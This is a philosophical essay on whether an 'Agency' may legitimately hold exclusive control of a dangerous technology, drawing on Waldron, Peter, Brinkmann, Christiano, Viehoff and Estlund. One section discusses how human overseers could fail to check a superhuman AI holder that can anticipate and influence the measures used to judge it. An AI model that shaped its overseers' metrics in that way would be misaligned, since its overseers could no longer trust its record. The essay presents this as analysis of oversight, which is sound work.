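If the Consortium's technicians took over the Agency's unguarded installations one night, hurt nobody, and ran everything slightly better from the next morning, the founders would call it theft. But the founders have claimed the right to control the technology because of the results they achieve, and the Consortium would now be achieving better ones. A principle that makes the Consortium's takeover wrong may well make the Agency's wrong too, since the Agency took the regulation of laboratories away from outsider governments, some of which were doing it competently.

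Other theories of territory avoid the objection by appealing to a nation's long history of transforming its land, to the consent of landowners, or to a people's claim to govern itself. The Agency is neither a nation nor a people, so it gets little support from these theories. They better support an outsider state that wants to keep inspectors off its territory.

### A rival that scores one point more

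As Taylor notes, functionalism has maximising and threshold versions, just as consequentialist accounts do. Choosing between these versions becomes a dilemma when two bodies each want to be the only holder. The following reconstruction of the dilemma uses invented scores out of 100 for how well each body would do as sole holder.

| | Agency | Consortium | Who has the title if the best body holds it | Who qualifies if the threshold is 70 |
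|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80 | 78 | Agency | Both |
| June | 80 | 81 | Consortium | Both |
| December | 82 | 81 | Agency | Both |

Under the maximising test, the Agency loses its title in June although its work is just as good as it was in January. Measurement error makes this worse. Suppose assessors measure each score with an independent error whose standard deviation is 3 points. If nothing else favours either body, a measured lead of one point makes it only about 59% likely that the Consortium is really better, and inspectors would shut down the Agency's installations on that basis.

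The threshold test is much steadier, but it gives neither body a reason to exclude the other. France and New Zealand can both pass a threshold and each keep its own territory, whereas the Agency and the Consortium both claim control over every laboratory on Earth. If passing gave a body an exclusive right, each would have a duty to yield to the other. Passing therefore entitles each of them, at most, to hold the technology. Raising the threshold to 80.5 would single out the Consortium in June, but only because the number was chosen after seeing the scores.

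Taylor objects to thresholds for a different reason. A high threshold leaves many imperfect states with too little protection, while a low one protects states that commit serious injustices. He proposes instead that a state loses protection in proportion to the wrongs it commits or threatens. A moderately unjust state might become liable to economic sanctions but not to occupation. Sanctions could still be wrong for other reasons, such as doing too much harm to third parties.

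On this view, the Agency would not lose its position just because a rival scored one point higher. If it concealed accidents, it might have to accept outside inspectors but not replacement. The same principle also protects the Consortium, because a careful laboratory that has wronged nobody has done nothing to make itself liable to closure. The founders could reply that the Consortium threatens others because it cannot avoid some risk of an accident, and some theorists think people can be liable to defensive force for threats they are not to blame for. But if the Agency runs the same risk, by this reasoning it is also liable to closure.

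### Coordination and the cost of change

The founders' most natural answer is that somebody has to control the technology and the Agency already does. Waldron makes a similar argument about states. He calls legitimacy an "exclusive characteristic", because only one organisation can have it for a given set of claims. Driving on the left and driving on the right are equally just, but a country has to choose one. Rival bodies that both enforce justice in the same territory will end up fighting, and their fights will be better organised than those between individuals. People are also more willing to contribute to a common effort when they are sure others are contributing to the same one.

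Since the reason for having one body is coordination, Waldron thinks anything that makes one candidate stand out is a reason to choose it. Usually it is enough that a state is already dominant and unchallenged. If there is a contest, there may be reason to prefer the more powerful or more popular contender.

If we grant that a single holder is best, this argument is strong. Suppose the world scores 80 with the Agency alone, 81 with the Consortium alone and 40 with both. If the Agency is already operating, the Consortium would make things much worse by starting up too. So the argument supports both keeping the technology with the Agency and excluding the Consortium, for as long as two holders would be that much worse than one. It does less to justify enforcement. A Consortium that accepted these scores and wanted the best result would stay out without being forced, and the inspectors are for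 outsiders who dispute the scores or want something else. Using force on those outsiders needs a further justification, such as the danger they pose to others.

The argument also supports whichever body currently controls the installations. If the Consortium changed the locks, it would be the dominant body the next morning, and the Agency would make things worse by trying to return. Waldron's theory excludes a brutal conqueror because it also requires an organisation to be just, but the Consortium's technicians hurt nobody and run the installations well. Popularity might not help the Agency either. Outsiders make up 60% of humanity, and if most of them would prefer the Consortium, it could be the obvious choice even before it took anything. A lottery between the two would coordinate everyone just as well, and neither body could improve its chances by acquiring more power.

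Changing holders also does some harm. Staff have to learn new equipment, patients miss treatments, and dangerous materials have to travel. If the scores measure the good each body would do in a year, and a change loses 10 points once, then replacing an Agency that scores 80 with a Consortium that scores 81 would take ten years to make up the loss. If the Consortium scored 85, it would take two years. These losses can therefore justify keeping the Agency over a slightly better rival, but not over a much better one. They are a reason not to hand over the Agency's installations, but they give no reason to stop an outsider from opening its own laboratory while the Agency stays in place.

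A body considering seizing the installations has to count these losses against its plan. Once it has succeeded, they become a reason to leave it in control, because restoring the Agency would cause them again. If the new holder scored 79, it would take ten years to make up the losses from restoring the Agency. A holder could also increase the losses from replacing it by training nobody outside its own staff.

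Indirect instrumentalism, which tests rules instead of single acts, offers the best remedy. A rule of never recognising a holder that took control by force may have better results than deciding each time whether a reversal is worth the trouble, because it discourages seizures. International law has adopted a similar rule. *A Theory of Annexation* observes that states could once acquire territory by force and that the law now strictly forbids it. It also argues that lawyers still look for a formal declaration of sovereignty, which encourages states to take territory without making one. A rule for the technology would need to depend on who actually controls the installations, so that it also covered any outside laboratory that the Agency had taken over by force and described as under temporary supervision.

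### The first to succeed

The Agency may have a claim because its founders mastered the technology first, but that claim doesn't depend on results. An equally early founder that scored 30 would have the same claim. Anyone who relies on being first has given up the idea that good outcomes entitle the Agency to its position.

Plausibly, the founders may keep and use what they built, at least if their use is safe. Excluding others is harder to defend on the ground that the founders built it first. Two farmers can't plant different crops in the same field, so the first to cultivate it has some reason to keep the second out. But a Consortium that works out the design for itself takes nothing from the Agency's installations. If building the technology first doesn't entitle the founders to exclude others, it doesn't justify enforcing the ban either.

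Ypi (2010) argues in *Permissive Theory of Territorial Rights* that citizens are entitled to the territory they collectively occupy if and only if they are also politically committed to establishing a global authority that realises just reciprocal relations. If the same condition applied to the technology, the founders' right to control it would depend on whether they were working towards a body that dealt justly with outsiders. An Agency that intended to keep outsiders off its council forever would fail the condition, however early it had started.

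A Consortium that later seizes the Agency's installations at least gains no claim from priority. But a state that sabotaged its competitors' laboratories and then finished first would have the same claim as one that finished first by working harder, unless we also require a fair win. We would then have to examine how the founders got ahead of everyone else.

### Degrees of legitimacy

Some theorists would say the mistake is the jump from full title at 80 to no title at 80. If legitimacy comes in degrees, the Agency and the Consortium can both be fairly legitimate, and a one-point difference matters little.

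In *Degrees of Legitimacy*, Brinkmann (2024) examines what it could mean for one institution to be more legitimate than another. He finds every existing proposal flawed or incomplete, but doesn't think the problems are insurmountable. He separates the grounds of legitimacy, the conditions that make an institution legitimate, from legitimacy itself, which most authors understand as a right to rule. The Agency's score of 80 measures the grounds. To call the Agency "more legitimate" than a rival, we also need to know how one body can have more of a right to rule than another.

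One proposal is that an institution is more legitimate if it rightly rules a larger share of the people it rules. If the Agency rightly rules only the founders' citizens, its share is 40%. It could raise this to 100% by releasing everyone else from the ban, but that would end its exclusive control. Brinkmann thinks that being able to raise the share this way counts against the proposal. He imagines the United States raising its share by disowning poor neighbourhoods it had failed, which looks like an evasion of its responsibilities. An outsider state that has asked to be left alone probably wouldn't see its own release as an evasion.

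Another proposal ranks types of right, from a bare permission to coerce up to a power to make law. A body could gain higher-ranked rights as it improved, but Brinkmann objects that three or four ranks are too few for the comparisons people want to make. A small improvement, such as from a score of 80 to 81, would usually leave a body with the same type of right.

A third proposal is that a more legitimate institution has a greater effect on what people ought to do. Brinkmann replies with the case of a morally dubious state that issues strict but necessary quarantine orders in a pandemic. Its citizens should comply because they already have a duty not to infect others, but the state has gained no new right to rule them. Similarly, when the Agency accurately warns that a method causes explosions, outsiders ought to stop using it, as they should if the warning came from the Consortium's engineers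 or a student.

Treating legitimacy as a matter of degree can thus soften the loss of title in June, and it may support the Agency's holding the technology and enforcing urgent safety rules. But it gives the Agency no reason to exclude a body that is equally or slightly more legitimate. If legitimacy depends only on current performance, this approach also rewards seizure, because a Consortium that seizes the installations and scores 81 is then more legitimate than the Agency.

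### Which institutions deserve shared support

Adams bases his modest standard of legitimacy on what Buchanan calls the metacoordination problem. Institutions help people coordinate, but people must first coordinate on which institutions to support. We solve this problem by asking whether an institution is good enough to warrant our shared support despite our disagreements. The exact scores then matter less, since people who disagree about whether the Agency deserves 76 or 84 can still agree to leave it alone.

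But people can support more than one institution. We can agree to leave thousands of clubs, firms and charities alone without choosing between them, and a standard modest enough to be widely accepted will probably admit the Consortium too. So the test supports a body's holding the technology but doesn't settle which of two acceptable bodies should have exclusive control.

Adams sets a higher standard for institutions that force people to comply. At the very least, they must be necessary for a goal that morality requires. Preventing a catastrophe is such a goal, so the Agency's enforcement could pass. But "necessary" can be read in two ways, which raises the dilemma about the scores again in a different form. If this particular body must be indispensable, the Agency and the Consortium each fail because the other exists, and neither is allowed to prevent the catastrophe. If only some body of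 this kind must be indispensable, both pass.

Adams's view deals with seizure better than the argument from coordination does. He thinks institutions, like individuals, have some leeway to act wrongly, so the Agency would not lose its right to function because of one bad decision. But an institution can forfeit that right by seriously violating people's rights. A Consortium that beat up the Agency's guards to get into the building could hardly claim that everyone should now leave it alone. The same would be true of an Agency that gained its monopoly by violently closing laboratories that endangered nobody.

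## Who judges the results and corrects a failing holder

Somebody has to know how well the Agency and the Consortium perform to give them 80 and 81 points. This is unusually difficult when a dangerous technology has a single holder. Before the founders take control, people can only forecast what the Agency will do with the technology. Afterwards, much of the Agency's work is secret, and there is no other laboratory to compare it with. Even people who agreed on every figure could disagree about which results were good or just.

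### Forecasts, records and standards

When the founders ask for exclusive control, the Agency has no record as sole holder. It may have run an excellent laboratory for years, but competitors were watching it and patients could go elsewhere, and exclusive control removes both conditions. Choosing the candidate with the most promising forecast also makes it more likely that the forecast is too high. If ten equally good bodies each forecast their own score, with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 10 points, the highest forecast will on average be about 15 points too high.

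Anyone who bases legitimacy on outcomes also has to choose between the Agency's actual results and the results the evidence supports expecting. If actual results count, nobody can know on the first day whether the Agency is legitimate. If expected results count, people can know, but the Agency could be legitimate on the first day and go on to do terrible harm.

Ten years later the Agency will have a record, but it may be hard to interpret. Suppose the diseases the technology can treat killed 10 million people a year when the Agency took control and kill 7 million a year now. The Agency claims credit for the difference.

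| What deaths would have done without exclusive control | Deaths in year ten without it | Lives the Agency saves in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed level | 10 million | 3 million |
| Fallen by 2% a year | 8.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Fallen by 4% a year | 6.6 million | −0.4 million |

Everybody here has the same accurate death statistics but disagrees about what licensed laboratories would have achieved. The ban closed the laboratories that could have provided evidence. Arneson's comparison with every feasible alternative, in *Debate*, depends on the outcomes in the middle column, which nobody can observe. Secrecy makes the comparison even harder, because the near-accidents that best show the danger might also reveal how the technology works.

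Better records would not settle disputes about value, such as whether saving more lives matters more than distributing the cures by need. One response is to ask the people affected. Prendergast (2023), in *Political Legitimacy as Grounded in the Wills of Citizens*, argues that if truths about what we should do depend on people's attitudes, then a theory that bases legitimacy on those truths may end up basing it on citizens' wills. The Agency would then have to find out what outsiders want before claiming to do good. If those truths don't depend on attitudes, a survey can't establish them, but outsiders still have no obvious reason to trust the founders' opinion.

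### Peter's two objections

In *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*, Peter (2020) distinguishes three kinds of theory. Will-based theories base legitimacy on what citizens want or consent to, belief-based theories on well-justified beliefs about what should be done, and fact-based theories on the truth about what should be done, whether or not anyone knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives utilitarian accounts as an example of fact-based theories.

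Peter objects to fact-based theories because nobody may be able to tell whether a decision is legitimate. In an example that Prendergast quotes, the British Parliament makes a series of haphazard decisions and ends up cancelling the country's departure from the European Union, which voters had chosen in 2016. Many citizens protest, and nobody is in a position to judge whether Parliament has done the right thing. If by luck it has, a fact-based theory implies that the decision is legitimate. Peter thinks this can't be correct, because we need legitimacy to settle what to do, and we can't settle that with a fact nobody can discover. She told the website Politika that legitimacy cannot be out of reach in political debate, though what justice requires often is.

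Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, also argues that lucky success doesn't give someone legitimate authority. A panicking flight attendant who shouts random instructions during an emergency may happen to get everyone off the plane, but he has no legitimate authority because he doesn't know what he is doing. An Agency whose untested safety code happened to work would be in the same position.

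Peter's requirement is weaker than it sounds, though, because strictly only one citizen needs access to what makes a decision legitimate. The Agency would meet it even if its director were the only person able to read the accident reports and judge them correctly, leaving outsiders unable to assess its decisions.

Peter's other objection is more serious for the founders. She argues that in politics the evidence often fails to identify the right choice, or even the people who know it. This is a problem if the Agency's authority depends on its experts having good enough evidence for their decisions. Questions about abortion, climate change or social services combine disputed facts with disputed values, so Peter expects them to soon go beyond what experts can settle. When they do, people can still agree on a compromise or appoint an arbitrator, and hold one another to the result. Her own theory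 is therefore a hybrid. If somebody has decisive justified beliefs about a decision, those beliefs make it legitimate. Otherwise, its legitimacy depends on how well it deals with citizens' conflicting wills.

On this view, the Agency's experts could have authority over whether a particular reactor design is stable. They probably wouldn't have authority over whether one holder is better than five licensed ones, because the evidence is limited and people disagree about how to weigh safety against equality. The decision to exclude outsiders would then have to take account of what outsiders want.

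According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Peter and Ross Mittiga ask whether undemocratic decisions can be legitimate when a threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust, and the democratic process is failing to act. The founders might meet these conditions when responding to an accident that is spreading across borders. To justify a permanent monopoly, they would need robust evidence for decades of decisions, which is much harder to get.

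### Brinkmann on legitimacy that nobody can detect

Brinkmann thinks Peter asks too much. He calls a value transparent if any observer with average mental capacities could feasibly find out whether something has it, and he argues that legitimacy is not transparent.

Brinkmann starts with a case that makes the opposite view attractive. Anthony's country conscripts him to fight in a war that is just, but only for reasons that top politicians and diplomats keep secret. He searches diligently and finds no justification for the war. Brinkmann concedes that it is troubling to make Anthony fight. An outsider who has to close a laboratory because of a secret accident report is in much the same position.

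Brinkmann's direct argument against transparency is that extreme injustice makes power illegitimate and ordinary people sometimes can't detect extreme injustice, so they sometimes can't detect illegitimacy. To show that injustice can be hidden, he describes Smith, a talented working-class student of colour at a prejudiced elite college. Smith's tutors are harsher with him than with his peers, his classmates demean him, and he eventually drops out. The dean sees only tough love and banter, and everyone, perhaps including Smith, concludes that he lacked talent. Brinkmann adds that people in past societies built on slavery or colonial exploitation couldn't always see that those societies were deeply unjust.

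Something similar could happen at the Agency. If its doctors kept ranking outsiders' diseases as low priorities, each ranking might look reasonable, and only careful statistics would reveal the injustice.

His indirect argument is that people use the idea of legitimacy partly to criticise existing power, but that power affects what people can know. If a government could be illegitimate only when ordinary people could find this out, it could avoid being illegitimate by keeping them ignorant enough. Critics of such a government therefore need an idea of legitimacy that doesn't depend on what its subjects can discover.

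Brinkmann agrees with Peter that legitimacy helps to settle disputes, but denies that this is its only function. He compares it to university grades, which both record merit and motivate students, so neither purpose alone determines how teachers should mark. Another argument for transparency is that institutions work only if people can see that those institutions deserve moral support. Brinkmann replies that governments can function on self-interest, habit or fear of punishment. The Agency can too.

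If these arguments succeed, a theory that bases legitimacy on outcomes isn't false merely because the outcomes are hard to know. But this gives little support to a holder that demands obedience today. An illegitimate Agency could also say "we may be legitimate even though you can't tell", so outsiders learn nothing from the claim. The direct argument should make outsiders more suspicious, since it shows that an Agency with no visible faults may be seriously unjust.

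The demand for obedience also goes beyond the permission to coerce that Brinkmann assumes is the minimum legitimacy contains. He does think that people can be under an authority without knowing it. His example is a feminist government whose laws bind its sexist subjects even though their prejudice keeps them from seeing that it has any right to rule. He adds that this isn't the normal relation between rulers and ruled. Outsiders, by contrast, can't judge the Agency because it withholds the evidence. Even if outsiders have a duty to obey that they can't detect, it is hard to blame them for disobeying, and the Agency could do more than anyone else to end their ignorance.

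### Ten good years and a new director

Suppose the evidence is excellent at first. For ten years the Agency saves 3 million lives a year, reports its accidents and sends cures wherever patients need them. A new director takes over in year eleven, but the figures barely change because the old staff still run the programmes. In year twelve the director shortens the safety tests, and in year thirteen the Agency starts delivering first to countries that support the founders in trade negotiations. By year fourteen the staff who objected have left and the accident reports are secret.

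If legitimacy depends on continuing good results, the Agency loses it at some point during these years. John Locke already held, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, that a government which oversteps natural law is no longer legitimate and its subjects no longer have to obey it. But outsiders who no longer have to obey the Agency may still be unable to correct it. They have no laboratories of their own, their best engineers have retired or joined the Agency, and the Agency's inspectors stop shipments of parts. A boycott would kill their own patients. The founders' parliaments could dismiss the director, but they have little reason to, because their citizens are now first in line for the cures.

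Such a holder could also use the technology to stay in power. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that artificial general intelligence could give states unprecedented powers of surveillance and entrench authoritarian practices. They also warn that if such AI spread rapidly to private groups, states might lose the ability to govern. Giving everyone the technology would make a bad holder easier to resist, but it could leave nobody able to keep order.

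The risk of a bad director in year eleven matters from the first year. Suppose good leadership saves 3 million lives a year, bad leadership causes 2 million deaths a year, and good leadership has a 5% chance each year of turning bad. If nobody can remove bad leadership, the Agency is expected to lose about 12 million lives on net over fifty years. If outsiders have a 50% chance each year of replacing bad leadership with good, it is expected to save about 128 million on net. The chance of ten good years in a row is 60% in both cases, so a perfect first decade doesn't show whether outsiders could remove bad leadership.

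A mechanism for removing bad leaders can also remove good ones, as the founders might object. But even if the mechanism doubled the yearly chance of good leadership turning bad to 10%, the expected gain would still be about 109 million lives. On these assumptions, a consequentialist should care more about whether people can correct the Agency than about how well it is likely to start.

### Remedies and what they do to exclusivity

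An indirect instrumentalist, who tests rules instead of single acts, would write rules for correcting the holder, such as expiry dates and inspections, into the Agency's founding agreement. Testing these rules is easier than testing the holder's performance, because many other institutions have used them, while a sole holder has no counterpart to compare it with. This approach also explains why the rules should apply even to a holder that seems to be doing well, since an exemption for good reports would cover any holder that could falsify one.

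Before the Agency starts work, the founders could begin by publishing the results that would count as failure. Central banks do something similar, as Rost notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026). Legislators can check whether inflation is on target without being able to run a central bank. People with very different ideas of justice could probably agree that three concealed accidents are too many, even if they never agreed on the Agency's overall score.

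The criteria should also cover who suffers when things go wrong. The philosopher Jake Monaghan argues that a procedure's reliability can't make power legitimate if the procedure has failed predictably or its failures fall disproportionately on certain people. By this standard, an Agency that made the right decision 99% of the time would still be defective if the harm from every mistake fell on outsiders. Published criteria leave the Agency's control as exclusive as before, but on their own they only help people recognize that it has failed.

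Outside inspectors could reduce some of the secrecy by certifying the accident figures without revealing any designs. But they will miss things. If they visit a random tenth of the Agency's sites each year and always recognise a fault when they see one, a hidden fault at a single site has a 35% chance of going undetected for ten years. Their findings also need consequences. Rost gives the example of the European Union, where national parliaments can object that a proposed law is a matter for the member states. Twelve of them did so in 2012, and the European Commission withdrew the proposal, but it said this was because the proposal lacked support among governments. The rules would have allowed the Commission to go ahead despite the objections.

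If inspectors may examine the technology but not operate it, the Agency formally keeps exclusive control. After a decade or two, though, almost everyone who understands the technology will have trained at the Agency. Independent inspectors would need somewhere else to gain practical experience, and even a small, closely watched training laboratory would mean that the Agency was no longer the only operator.

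If the Agency's control expires on a set date, outsiders don't have to remove a bad Agency, because it has to win renewal to stay in control. The Roman Republic limited its dictators to six months. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, resolved a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned immediately. Rost points out that dictators like him had only a limited advantage over everyone else, belonged to a community that expected them to step down, and risked their reputations if they stayed. Cincinnatus would have been much harder to dismiss if he had controlled the only cure for a common disease.

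The Agency would have exclusive control until the last day of its term. If no other body could run the technology the next day, the only alternative to renewing a bad Agency would be to let patients die. An expiry date is therefore a serious threat only if another body is ready to take over, and getting ready probably requires some access to the technology beforehand.

Custody of the technology could also be divided, with the founders holding the equipment and a council of outsiders holding the codes, so that neither could operate it alone. If each side independently has a 10% chance of coming under bad leadership, there is a 1% chance that both do, but a 19% chance that at least one does, and either side can stop the cures. Control is still exclusive in the sense that nobody outside the arrangement may use the technology, but the founders and the council now hold it jointly, whereas they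 would be two separate holders if each could operate it alone.

A right of exit does the most to weaken exclusivity. A founding state could exit by withdrawing its money and staff. Outsiders never joined, so their exit would have to be permission to build their own installation. This permission could take effect only if the Agency failed its published criteria, so its control would stay exclusive while it performed well. But if an installation takes eight years to build, outsiders who got permission in year fourteen would have no installation until year twenty-two. To build sooner, they would already need trained engineers, tested designs and perhaps a finished installation under seal. These preparations would also make it easier to break the ban while the Agency was behaving well, which exclusive control is supposed to prevent. Storing parts that take a year to assemble might be a compromise,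 but the faster outsiders can replace the Agency, the less exclusive its control is.

### Overseers who cannot follow the work

All of these remedies depend on outsiders being able to understand the Agency's work if they had access to it. Rost considers a holder they couldn't understand, an AI system far more capable than any human institution. He assumes that it sincerely tries to fulfil a limited mandate and that people have the constitutional power to suspend or dissolve it. His argument is conceptual, and he doesn't predict whether anyone will build such a system.

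Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes, although its developer kept the workings secret. Disclosing them could in principle have solved that problem. If a system's reasoning were beyond human minds, people could read all of it and still not know whether to accept its decisions.

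Raz's service conception seems to avoid the difficulty, because you can have good reason to follow an authority with an excellent record even if you don't understand its reasoning. But Rost thinks the record would become unreliable. The system might change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it, and it could anticipate and influence the measures people use to judge it. Overseers couldn't tell whether those measures were still good without the abilities they lack.

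Ordinary checks would also stop making up for one another's failures. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question it and politicians can replace its leaders. Suppose three checks like these each miss a serious abuse 20% of the time. If they are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if they all depend on the same overseers' understanding and fail together whenever that understanding fails, all three miss it 20% of the time.

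This pessimism may be excessive for the most obvious results. Patients know whether they have recovered, and a census can count deaths whoever runs the hospitals. People could detect a disaster from these facts, though perhaps not its cause, and they might miss a slow decline or unfair priorities. Rost himself suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can assess the outcomes. But he expects the restriction to erode, because each legislature that sees the system succeed in one area has a good reason to give it control of another, and every step may be democratic.

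He also suggests using several systems that check one another. There would no longer be a single holder if different bodies owned them, but systems all owned by one Agency might share the flaws they were supposed to catch.

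## Procedural views: who must have a say

So far, votes, inspections and dismissals have mattered because they help keep the Agency's results good. Proceduralists think the founders would owe outsiders a say even if it improved nothing.

Proceduralism has a pure and a mixed form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pure proceduralists hold that a decision is legitimate if it results from an appropriate process, whatever the decision is. They argue that people will always disagree about which outcomes are good, so only a fair way of settling the disagreement can make the result legitimate. Mixed views require both a fair process and reasonably good results. If a world assembly voted, after a full and fair debate, to send every cure to three rich countries, a pure proceduralist would probably have to accept the decision as legitimate, while someone with a mixed view could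 reject it. Both views require a fair process, so saving lives isn't enough to make the Agency legitimate.

### Two Agencies with the same results

In two imaginary worlds, an Agency saves 3 million lives a year, sends its cures to the same patients and closes the same laboratories. In the first world, everyone under the ban helps elect an assembly, which appoints the Agency's director, sets its priorities and can dismiss the director at any time. In the second, the Agency's council chooses its own successors and answers to nobody. Many people will feel that something is wrong in the second world, although everyone there is just as healthy and safe as in the first.

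An instrumentalist can explain this feeling. Rulers who answer to nobody tend to get worse, and we can't easily set that expectation aside for the sake of a story. Although the two Agencies have the same record, their prospects differ because only the people in the first world can remove a leadership that turns bad.

To test the explanation, suppose that the two Agencies will always have identical results, and that everyone knows this. The feeling gets weaker but arguably doesn't disappear. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, gives a domestic example in which some of it remains. A couple want to lead a Christian marriage, and one of them is a church deacon who knows far more than the other about what that requires. They would come closer to their ideal if the deacon made all the important decisions. But Viehoff thinks they would lose something, because they would no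 longer live together as equals.

The instrumentalist can again count equality among the outcomes, in which case the second Agency's results are worse. The question is then whether equal standing is one good among others that can be traded for more of something else. Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, imagines a legislature that forbids one innocent citizen to vote in an election or two. He thinks even this small violation can justify overturning the law, because the violation is so clear. Someone who only added up the consequences would find that the citizen had lost very little, since a single vote hardly ever changes an election. People who agree with Christiano about this case probably don't regard equal standing as just one more good to be added up.

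Outsiders may have to obey the second Agency even if it wrongs them. Viehoff describes a "Hobbesian democrat", who thinks that only democracy treats people with equal respect, but that a state's authority comes from its ability to keep order. Such a person would tell the council to hold elections and tell outsiders to comply in the meantime. To give outsiders a reason to refuse, a proceduralist has to show that authority depends on the procedure.

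### Public equality and equal power

Christiano's *The Constitution of Equality* offers the principle of public equality as the link. It requires us, when we make laws, to treat people as equals in ways they can see. We are poor judges of one another's interests and we disagree about justice, so even a decision that gives everyone's interests equal weight can look like contempt to the people it disappoints. If the Agency ranks a country's most common disease ninetieth, patients there can't tell whether it weighed their lives fairly, but they can tell whether they had the same vote as everyone else.

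Christiano thinks the same principle supports liberal rights and a minimum income, and that when a democratic assembly knowingly violates the core of these rights, its decision has no authority. He describes the value of democracy as intrinsic but conditional. Pleasure may be similar, since people want it for its own sake, but a sadist's pleasure in cruelty may have no value. On this view, if a world assembly elected the Agency's director and then voted to imprison foreign physicists for what they know, nobody would have to respect that vote.

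Viehoff doubts that public equality can produce a duty to obey. Respect for your judgement gives me reason to protect your freedom to form and express it, and perhaps to let you vote. It doesn't obviously require me to do what you voted for when I know you are wrong. Some reply that sharing in collective decisions is part of being autonomous. Viehoff answers that binding majority votes give each of us a tiny share of control over millions of other lives and take away much of our control over our own. If he is right, Christiano has shown that outsiders should have a vote on the ban, but not that a country that loses the vote must close its laboratory.

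Viehoff's own argument starts from friendship and marriage. To relate to each other as equals, he thinks, people need three things:

- They give each other's interests the same weight in matters that bear on the relationship.
- They have the same rights within it.
- Neither has much more power than the other to decide how they live together. Viehoff calls this nonsubjection.

A couple can both want what is best for the two of them and have equal rights, but still fail the third condition if one partner is so much richer that he or she always has the final say in their arguments. The second Agency could fail it in the same way, because its council would decide everything even if it cared about everyone equally and applied the ban to its own citizens as strictly as to outsiders.

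Procedures can have authority because people who disagree often still need a common rule. If they settle the matter by strength or wealth, they stop being equals, so they have to accept the ruling of a procedure that their unequal power hasn't shaped. Someone who disobeys the ruling and relies on superior strength makes them unequal again.

Viehoff's requirement is that nobody has more say than anyone else, and this can be met without giving anyone a say. Flipping a coin preserves equality, and so does an impartial arbitrator from outside the relationship, because her power over the two sides doesn't put either above the other. This gives the second Agency a possible defence, because if its council had no stake in any dispute between countries, it could perhaps settle those disputes without making any country subordinate to another. The twelve founders can't use this defence, because they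 are parties to the most important dispute, over who may have the technology.

It is also unclear whether founders and outsiders are in the kind of relationship that ought to be equal. Viehoff extends the ideal from friends to fellow citizens partly because our culture already does so, and that reason is much weaker between countries. His other reason applies better between countries. Laws shape private relationships, so unequal control over the laws can spoil them. If a physicist in a founding state and a physicist in an outsider state are old friends, but only one of them has a vote on what both may study, they might find it harder to deal with each other as equals.

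According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Niko Kolodny and Viehoff both argue that only democracy avoids subordinating some citizens to the decisions of others, although Viehoff's article leaves room for the coin and the arbitrator. *Social Equality and Democratic Authority* considers two starting points for such arguments: an analogy with personal relationships, and a basic judgement that unequal power is objectionable unless something mitigates it. It concludes that neither succeeds on its own. *Democracy and Social Equality* uses a series of cases to argue that political inequality is at most contingently connected with social inequality.

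Some everyday examples seem to support the critics. A Norwegian who lives in Denmark can't vote in Danish general elections, but few people would call her the Danes' inferior. However, she can vote in Norway and move back there, whereas outsiders can't vote on the Agency's ban anywhere or move anywhere to escape it.

### Expertise and reasonable objections

The founders could say that their council knows more than any assembly would. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) says that inferring a right to rule from greater knowledge commits the expert/boss fallacy. He replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor, who knows more about surgery than the patient does, gets the right to operate mainly from the patient's consent.

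Estlund argues that if those who know best should rule, then the followers of whichever religion is true should rule everyone who doubts it, including people with no way of recognising that it is true. He thinks this can't be right, and that a justification for power has to be acceptable to every *qualified* point of view. A qualified view needn't be true, but some views are disqualified, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others. Objections based on disqualified views have no weight.

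Although he rejects rule by experts, Estlund doesn't think fairness is enough. If it were, we could replace elections with coin flips, which cost far less and treat everyone equally by giving nobody any influence over the result. Almost nobody would accept this, so we seem to want a procedure that takes account of what people think and tends to get things right. According to his theory, epistemic proceduralism, a law is binding if it comes from a procedure that does better than chance and is the most accurate of those acceptable to all qualified points of view. He compares this to a jury trial. A jailer shouldn't release a prisoner just because he thinks the jury made a mistake, but he would have no reason to respect a verdict reached at random.

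Suppose the founders' council gets 90% of its decisions right, a world assembly gets 75% right, and a coin flip gets 50% right. If outsiders have qualified doubts about the council, the assembly should decide under Estlund's theory. That means 15 more mistakes in every hundred decisions, and with this technology some of them could be deadly. A consequentialist will think it absurd to accept those extra mistakes. Estlund's best answer is that outsiders have reason to doubt the 90% figure, because the founders supply it.

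Estlund also answers outsiders who object that they never agreed. We usually think that agreement given at gunpoint doesn't count, and he suggests that under some conditions a refusal doesn't count either. An outsider's refusal to report radioactive leaks to its neighbours might be an example. It is harder to see why a refusal to leave the technology entirely to twelve other states wouldn't count.

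John Rawls applies a similar requirement to constitutions. Under his liberal principle of legitimacy, political power is legitimate only when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational people, can endorse. The Agency would therefore need a charter that reasonable outsiders could endorse. It wouldn't need universal agreement about which disease to study next, because the principle covers only constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice. Outsiders could probably endorse inspections of every laboratory on Earth. It is hard to imagine them endorsing a clause that lets twelve named states choose the director forever, because only people in those states have an obvious reason to accept it.

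Rawls wrote about citizens of a single democracy, and he set a less demanding standard for international society, where he didn't require every people to be democratic. The requirement also depends on who counts as reasonable. If the founders decide this, they can call every critic of the ban reckless and then claim that all reasonable people accept it. Mill's exception for "barbarians" has the same problem. A fairer test would disqualify outsiders only for views that would also disqualify a founder, such as indifference to whether other countries' citizens live or die.

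These tests are better for ruling out charters than for choosing one. Reasonable people could perhaps accept a single operator under a world council, but they could also accept licensed national laboratories or a complete prohibition. Acceptability therefore doesn't by itself justify giving any body a monopoly.

### Can a vote establish exclusive control?

A fair procedure helps with one problem that results couldn't solve. The Agency scored 80 and the Consortium 81, which gave neither a secure claim to be the only holder. If everyone bound by the outcome had voted between them, the winner would have a claim that the loser lacked, and would keep it even if the scores changed in June. A body that seized the installations would have no such claim, however well it ran them. But a vote gives the winner this claim only if the voters had the standing to decide for everyone else and chose to have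 a single holder.

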